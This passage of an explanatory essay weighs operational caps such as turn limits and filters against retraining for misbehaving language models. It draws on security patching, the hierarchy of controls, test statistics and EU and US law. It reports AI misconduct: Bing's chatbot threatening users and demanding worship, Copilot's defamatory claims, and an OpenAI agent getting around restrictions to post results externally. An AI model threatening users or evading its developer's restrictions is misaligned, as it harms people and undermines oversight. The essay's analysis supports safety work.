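The explanation fits some of the reports better than others. The demand for worship depended on one prompt that users passed around, and the prompt didn't always work. In IBTimes UK's *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells*, a reporter tried it and got a polite answer. The emoji prompt also reads like a provocation, but a Digital Trends reporter who had assumed the screenshots were fake tried it and got similarly unsettling replies. Fraser's question is harder to dismiss, because a person in despair might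 well ask it, and a service used by millions has to expect that.

Similar behavior did come back, but it is much less clear that the turn limit had been hiding it. Fraser's exchange went wrong within a single reply, which no turn limit could have prevented. Microsoft may have concentrated on length and overlooked other triggers for the same disposition, in which case the limit hid the fault by making it look like a problem of long chats. But Microsoft had also had a year to change the model, so the 2024 fault may have been a new one with similar symptoms.

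Gwern had predicted that a model could also pick up the Sydney character from the published conversations, even if Microsoft removed it from the original model. The conversations were now widely available online, where a chatbot with web search could read them and developers would collect them as training data for later models.

Microsoft could have tested the first two explanations by running the 2024 prompts through the 2023 model and the 2023 conversations through the 2024 model. It published no such comparison. Its public statement mentioned only filters, so as far as outsiders can tell, the company responded to the second round of trouble with another cap.

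Copilot's false and defamatory statements are a clearer case of recurrence. The AI Incident Database reports that Microsoft's attempts to remove them worked only temporarily, and the statements reportedly returned. Blocking particular statements doesn't change the model's tendency to produce them, so they can reappear if the block has a gap.

### A more capable successor

In 2023, Bing's chatbot could write threats but had almost no means of carrying them out. The AI researcher John Wentworth, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that most of the replies weren't examples of misalignment. A model that writes about killing someone may not be planning to do it, just as a model that invents a book title isn't remembering a book. Wentworth wanted evidence of harm, or of text designed to cause it. Mowshowitz agreed that there was a similar gap in the research behind Hubinger's hypothesis, which found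 that larger models more often expressed a desire for things like resources. Expressing that desire is very different from pursuing them.

The distinction matters less for an agent with tools, because it reads its own earlier text before choosing its next action. A threat that began as role-play becomes part of the context for a command. A developer might leave a fault in place because it only produces unpleasant words, then use the same training methods on a model that can act.

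OpenAI's long-running model offers some support for this, because it got around restrictions that had stopped earlier models from posting results to an outside site. OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether the earlier models were just as inclined to post the results but less able to, or were more willing to accept a restriction.

The idea that size itself makes such faults harder to remove has less support. GPT-4 behaved much better in ChatGPT than in Bing, and in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, retraining methods found on one model also worked on larger ones. Neither result covers models as capable as those of late 2026, and the developers of those models report that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations. Hubinger's hypothesis is still a conjecture, but it is reasonable to keep testing it.

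The best reply is that a successor has its own weights, so retraining Bing's model in 2023 would not have repaired any model that Microsoft adopted later. A developer about to replace a model may do better to cap the old one and apply what it has learned to training the new one. The test for the fault, the training data, and an understanding of the cause all carry over, and a developer can work on them while a cap is in place. The reply fails if the developer has skipped that work because of the cap.

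### Faults in the service itself

These arguments apply only to faults in the model's weights. When the fault is elsewhere, changing the service fixes the fault itself. Anthropic fixed Claude Code's forgetfulness by correcting a bug in the surrounding software, and xAI stopped one set of offensive Grok posts by deleting old instructions. Part of Bing's trouble may also have come from outside the weights. If the model confused the user's words with its own or with search results, labeling them corrected the problem more directly than retraining the model to cope with a badly organized context would have.

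Many developers also intend some restrictions to be permanent, however good the model becomes. In its transparency note for Copilot, Microsoft describes safety work on the underlying models before release, followed by several classifiers that check each prompt together with the conversation history and the system message. Microsoft uses the classifiers because no model is perfect, not because it has given up on improving the model.

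Combining a filter with retraining can prevent more failures than either does alone. If a model fails on one message in 1,000 and a filter misses one failure in ten, a failure reaches a user in one message in 10,000. If retraining then cuts the model's failures to one in 5,000, that falls to one message in 50,000. This assumes that the filter catches the same share of the remaining failures. It will often catch a smaller share, because the unusual inputs that still cause a retrained model to fail are likely to be hard for the filter too.

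Layers can also hide faults from the people who maintain them. If the service counts only the failures that reach users, the model in this example could get five times worse while the filter became five times better, and the total would stay the same. Recording the model's failures before the filter acts avoids this and takes little extra work.

### Virtual patches and compensating controls

An operational cap closely resembles a virtual patch in computer security, which is a rule, usually in a firewall, that blocks attempts to exploit a known flaw without changing the flawed program. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a particular kind of text. Many organizations blocked that text at the firewall while they searched for every program that contained Log4j. Attackers soon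 found other ways of writing the text, so the rules gave organizations more time to install the update but did not replace it.

Security teams normally treat a virtual patch as temporary. They accept a permanent one when no real patch is coming, for example because an old machine's manufacturer has gone out of business. In such cases, they often also isolate the machine from the network.

A compensating control can last longer. It is an alternative safeguard for an organization that can't meet a security requirement in the prescribed way. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, allows one if the company has a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint. The alternative must match the intent and rigor of the original requirement and go beyond the standard's other requirements. The company must document the control and have it reviewed every year,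 but it can stay in place for many years if it keeps passing.

Computer security also has a partial answer to masking. Researchers list known flaws in a public catalog under permanent numbers, and each entry stays whether or not a firewall blocks the attack. Anyone who uses the same software in another product can look up the flaw. A database of AI incidents records what went wrong in particular cases, but a programmer can't use it to find out whether a given set of weights still has the fault.

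The comparison with software security is weakest on the repair. A software patch changes identifiable lines of code, and the vendor can check that the old attack no longer works. Retraining adjusts billions of numbers at once, may alter unrelated behavior, and can fix the fault only on the test cases. Security engineers strongly prefer a real patch to a firewall rule because they can be confident that the patch works, but developers can't yet be as confident in retraining. Firewall rules are also designed to stop attackers, whereas a model can misbehave when a user makes an ordinary request.

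### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety professionals rank protective measures by how reliably they work. The usual ranking has five levels, from removing the hazard at the top to giving the worker protective equipment at the bottom. The right-hand column gives approximate equivalents for a language model.

| Level | In a workshop that uses a toxic solvent | In a service built on a language model |
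|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop doing the work that needs the solvent | Withdraw the model or the feature |
| Substitution | Use a less toxic solvent | Roll back or retrain |
| Engineering controls | Enclose the process or ventilate the room | Turn limits, filters and routing |
| Administrative controls | Shorten shifts and train the staff | Usage rules and break reminders |
| Protective equipment | Give workers respirators | Advise users to check the answers |

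Turn limits and filters are in the middle of this ranking. Like a ventilation hood, they work without anyone having to remember them, so they should be more dependable than a notice asking a teenager to take a break. Engineering controls are often permanent, and they don't necessarily hide a fault. A circular saw has a guard because its blade must be sharp to be useful. The same reasoning supports a permanent filter on a model whose knowledge of chemistry is valuable to most users but could be used dangerously by a few.

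Stricter conditions apply to measures lower in the ranking. The US rule on respirators requires employers to use engineering controls against contaminated air as far as feasible. It permits respirators as a temporary measure while the employer installs those controls, or as a lasting one when effective controls aren't feasible.

A filter on a model differs from ventilation in a factory because people who want harmful output look for ways around it. Retraining a model is also less certain than replacing a solvent. Replacing a solvent can still go wrong. Some furniture makers replaced an older solvent in their glue with 1-bromopropane, which turned out to damage workers' nerves. But a factory can study a new chemical before using it, and the chemical will have the same properties on every shift, while a retrained model may behave differently in tests than with a user whose conversation resembles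 none of them.

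## Deciding whether a cap may stay

A developer should need a reason to keep a cap on a misbehaving model, just as an employer may rely on respirators only when better controls are on the way or none are feasible. The developer should review that reason at fixed dates. Six questions help to decide whether it is good enough.

### What to ask about a cap

The developer can test whether the service detects the trigger by replaying recorded failures and counting how many the cap would have stopped in time. If a third of the failures came in the first five turns, a five-turn limit would not have stopped them.

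The developer should also ask whether the cap covers every route to the model. It helps to list each route, including the programming interface and any version that staff use, with its share of use and whether the cap applies. The list should include downloaded weights, which the developer can't cap.

Whether a cap may stay depends partly on whether users can get around it by starting a new conversation, and whether memory or a pasted transcript then restores the old context. The developer can measure how many interrupted users return within a few minutes and how much of the old conversation carries over.

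Some faults are serious enough that one remaining failure is too many. A cap that cuts insults from 100 a day to three is adequate, but three replies a day that encourage suicide would still be unacceptable. Retraining rarely brings failures to zero either, so for faults this serious the developer may have to pause the feature while working on the model.

The fifth question is what useful work the cap prevents. The number of interrupted conversations is easy to find but can be misleading, because the cap interrupts the people who use the service most in a single sitting. The number of lost turns is a better measure, and asking a sample of the interrupted users what they were doing is better still.

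Finally, is anyone still testing the model without the cap? If not, the developer can't answer the other questions for the model's next version.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A service has 1 million conversations a day. Of these, 80% last 3 turns, 15% last 10 turns and 5% last 40 turns. The model fails more often as a conversation goes on.

| Position in conversation | Turns per day | Failures per million turns | Failures per day |
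|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 1–5 | 3.4 million | 1 | 3.4 |
| Turns 6–15 | 1.25 million | 10 | 12.5 |
| Turns 16–40 | 1.25 million | 100 | 125 |
| All | 5.9 million | – | 140.9 |

The 3.4 million early turns come from 800,000 conversations of 3 turns and the first 5 turns of the other 200,000. The last row of the table shows the starting point, 140.9 failures a day without a cap.

The developer considers a limit of 5 turns, a limit of 15 turns, and retraining that cuts the failure rate by 65% at every turn. The effect of a limit depends on what users do when they reach it.

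| Response | Conversations interrupted | Failures per day if users stop | If they restart with a clean context | If memory carries the context over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 140.9 | 140.9 | 140.9 |
| 5-turn cap | 20% | 3.4 | 5.9 | 140.9 |
| 15-turn cap | 5% | 15.9 | 23.9 | 140.9 |
| Retraining | 0% | 49.3 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Retraining and 15-turn cap | 5% | 5.6 | 8.4 | 49.3 |

If each new chat starts without the earlier context, retraining would have to cut failures by 96% to do as well as the 5-turn cap. Users still take all 5.9 million turns, but every turn is now among the first five of its chat, where the model fails once in a million turns. If memory carries the full context over, the cap prevents no failures, and even modest retraining is better.

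Real users will do a mixture of these things. Suppose half of the interrupted users stop, 30% restart with a clean context and 20% restart with the old context. The 5-turn cap then leaves about 32 failures a day, mostly from the 20% who restart with the old context. Before lowering the cap further, the developer should check what its memory feature puts into a new chat.

If users stopped when they reached the 5-turn cap, it would also reduce use of the service by 2.5 million turns a day, or 42%, even though it interrupts only 20% of conversations. Under the same assumption, the 15-turn cap would reduce use by 21%.

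If users stop at the limit, the 15-turn cap interrupts 50,000 conversations and prevents 125 failures, or 400 interruptions for each failure. Tightening the cap to 5 turns interrupts another 150,000 conversations and prevents another 12.5 failures, or 12,000 interruptions for each. That is far too many to prevent a rude remark, but probably acceptable if the failure could kill someone.

Once retraining has cut every failure rate by 65%, the 15-turn cap prevents only about 44 failures a day for the same 50,000 interruptions, or about 1,140 interruptions per prevented failure. A cap that was clearly worthwhile before retraining may be hard to justify afterward, even though the retrained model still fails more in long conversations than in short ones.

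The case for a turn limit fails if conversation length doesn't trigger the failures. Suppose the model produces the same 140.9 failures a day, but at an equal rate of about 24 per million at every turn. If users restart after reaching the cap, they still take 5.9 million turns and encounter 140.9 failures, whether the limit is 5 turns or 15. If they stop instead, the 5-turn cap cuts failures by 42%, to 81.2, but only because people use the service 42% less. Retraining still reduces them to 49.3.

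### Exit conditions

When a developer imposes a cap, it should write down the conditions for lifting it, before anyone has results to defend. The conditions should name the test, the settings to test in (with memory switched on, for example), the highest acceptable failure rate, and the person who decides. They should also include a date for reconsidering the cap if the repair isn't ready, so that a temporary cap doesn't become permanent without anyone choosing to keep it.

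For the invented service, the condition might be that the model fails at most 10 times per million turns after turn 15, down from 100 before the repair, and does no worse than before on ordinary conversations.

The person who decides whether a cap stays should not be responsible for a product that depends on longer chats. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the text of a voluntary EU code for developers of the most advanced models, similarly suggests that an executive who monitors a model's risks should not also be in charge of research or product development. Under the code, developers should also describe the foreseeable conditions in which their reasons for considering a model safe would no longer hold. A developer can write conditions for putting a cap back in the same way.

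### How many conversations without a failure

Suppose a repaired model gets through 300 test conversations without failing. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If the chance of failure in each conversation is *p*, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a small *p*, this falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. So if a developer sees no failures in *n* conversations, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below:

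3 ÷ *n*

Under the statistical rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 after 300 conversations without a failure. If the developer allows for a failure or two, it needs a larger test.

| Claimed failure rate | Conversations needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 | about 630 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
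| At most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

A model that only just meets the claimed rate will usually fail the test. In the worked example, retraining reduces the chance of a failure in a 40-turn conversation from about 1 in 380 to about 1 in 1,100. That satisfies a limit of 1 in 1,000, but the model would have only about a 6% chance of completing 3,000 such conversations without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 13,000. A developer that expects a modest improvement should therefore plan a larger test that allows some failures, and should set the test size and the number of allowed failures in advance. If it keeps testing until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

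The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the monitor catches only half of them, the developer needs twice as many conversations. The conversations must resemble real use, and 3,000 of them with the same 30 volunteers are weaker evidence than 3,000 with different people.

When a fault is very serious, testing alone can't justify lifting the cap. To support a claim that the fault occurs in at most 1 in 10 million conversations, a developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure, far more than people could carefully check. The developer would have to keep the cap unless it had another kind of evidence, such as proof that the model no longer has access to the tool it misused.

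### Raising the limit in stages

Even a good test can miss something, so lifting a cap gradually is safer, as Microsoft did with Bing's turn limit. Each stage can raise the limit, the number of users, or both. OpenAI began with limited internal access when it restored its long-running model.

In the worked example, the developer might raise the limit from 15 turns to 20 for a random 10% of users. About 5,000 conversations a day would use the extra 5 turns, adding 25,000 turns a day. If the fault is unchanged, these turns would produce 2.5 failures a day. If the repair has lowered the failure rate of late turns to that of early turns, they would produce about one failure every 40 days.

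The difference is large enough for a simple stopping rule. The stage lasts 12 days, and the limit returns to 15 as soon as a second failure occurs. The rule has a 96% chance of ending the stage within two days if the fault is unchanged, and about a 4% chance of ending it by mistake if the repair has worked that well. Twelve days without a failure would mean 300,000 clean turns, enough to support the condition of at most 10 failures per million.

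The retrained model from the example would almost certainly not pass. Retraining cut its failures by 65%, but it still fails 35 times per million late turns, so the developer could expect about ten failures in 12 days. The developer would have to keep the cap and continue the repair, or decide openly that its condition had been too strict.

A successful stage is evidence only for the turns it covers. Turns 16 to 20 may be safe while turn 35 is not, so the developer needs new results at each new limit. Each stage also has to last long enough for late complaints to arrive. A user may need weeks to realize that a chatbot has encouraged a false belief, and a 12-day stage would end before that user complained.

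### What the law requires

None of the main laws on advanced AI in the EU, California and New York specifically requires a developer to retrain a misbehaving model. Some require a correction but let the developer choose the method, and others require little more than a report.

The EU's AI Act places its clearest duty to correct on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is, roughly, the company that puts a system on the market. High-risk systems include those used for certain purposes in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and some AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules. Under *Article 20*, as published by the European Commission, a provider with reason to think that such a system breaks the act's rules must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate".

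The article applies to the whole system, including the software around the model, so a filter or turn limit could be enough if it brings the system back within the rules. Nobody has tested that reading, because the duty doesn't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

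The European Commission's *Article 73* also requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. A provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Retraining could have that effect if the company kept no copy of the old model. A developer should save the weights, the system prompt and the filter settings from the time of the incident before changing any of them.

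A chatbot for general conversation may not count as high-risk, but the general-purpose model behind it can come under separate rules if it has systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold now under review. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents along with "possible corrective measures". These duties began in August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement.

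A provider can follow the voluntary code to show that it complies. The code lists output filters, fine-tuning and staged access as examples of safety measures, without ranking them. Under the code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the risk. A developer could apparently close a case by adding a cap, without changing the weights.

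An assessment of the cap could not ignore the underlying model. The code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers bring out the full range of what the model can do. A careful developer would want similar uncapped testing anyway. The code also calls for a description of each safety measure's limitations, and gives the example of training that makes later misbehavior harder to identify.

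*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request mitigation measures when an evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a provider offers commitments, the Commission may make them binding, so a promise to retrain by a certain date could become enforceable.

California's law asks for less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

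- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

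Most faults in this field fall well short of that threshold. A flattering or insulting chatbot would not normally qualify. Even a death linked to a chatbot's advice might not qualify, because it would probably have to count as loss of control, which the law doesn't define. The EU code would require a report within 10 days if the model's involvement had led to the death.

The Californian report needs to include only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to include a plan for repair. But developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they respond to critical incidents. A company that promised in its framework to retrain after certain incidents could face a penalty of up to $1 million if it didn't. The law therefore makes written exit conditions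 somewhat enforceable, though it may also encourage companies to promise very little.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same thresholds and four kinds of incident as California's law, but applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Like California's law, it requires companies to report incidents and follow their own frameworks, but doesn't separately require them to repair the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out that New York's law differs in practice by setting a much shorter deadline for reports and allowing penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

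| Law | Who is covered | Deadline for reporting an incident | Duty to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses or in regulated products | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Must mitigate the risk, by a method of their choice |
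| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | None, apart from what a large developer's own framework promises |
| New York RAISE Act | The same developers, for models with a link to New York | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | None, apart from what a large developer's own framework promises |

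Retraining can also create paperwork that a cap avoids. In both states, a developer that releases a substantially modified version of a covered model must publish a new transparency report. Under the EU code, it must reassess the risks before releasing a version whose behavior has changed materially. These rules are sensible because retraining can have side effects, but they give a company in a hurry another reason to settle for a filter.

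The state reports will do little to help other companies that use the same weights. Both states exempt incident reports from public records laws, and they will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

New York's new AI oversight office can write additional rules on reporting and publication, and Governor Kathy Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A kill switch would let someone stop a dangerous model quickly, but the developer would still need to decide when it was safe to switch it back on.
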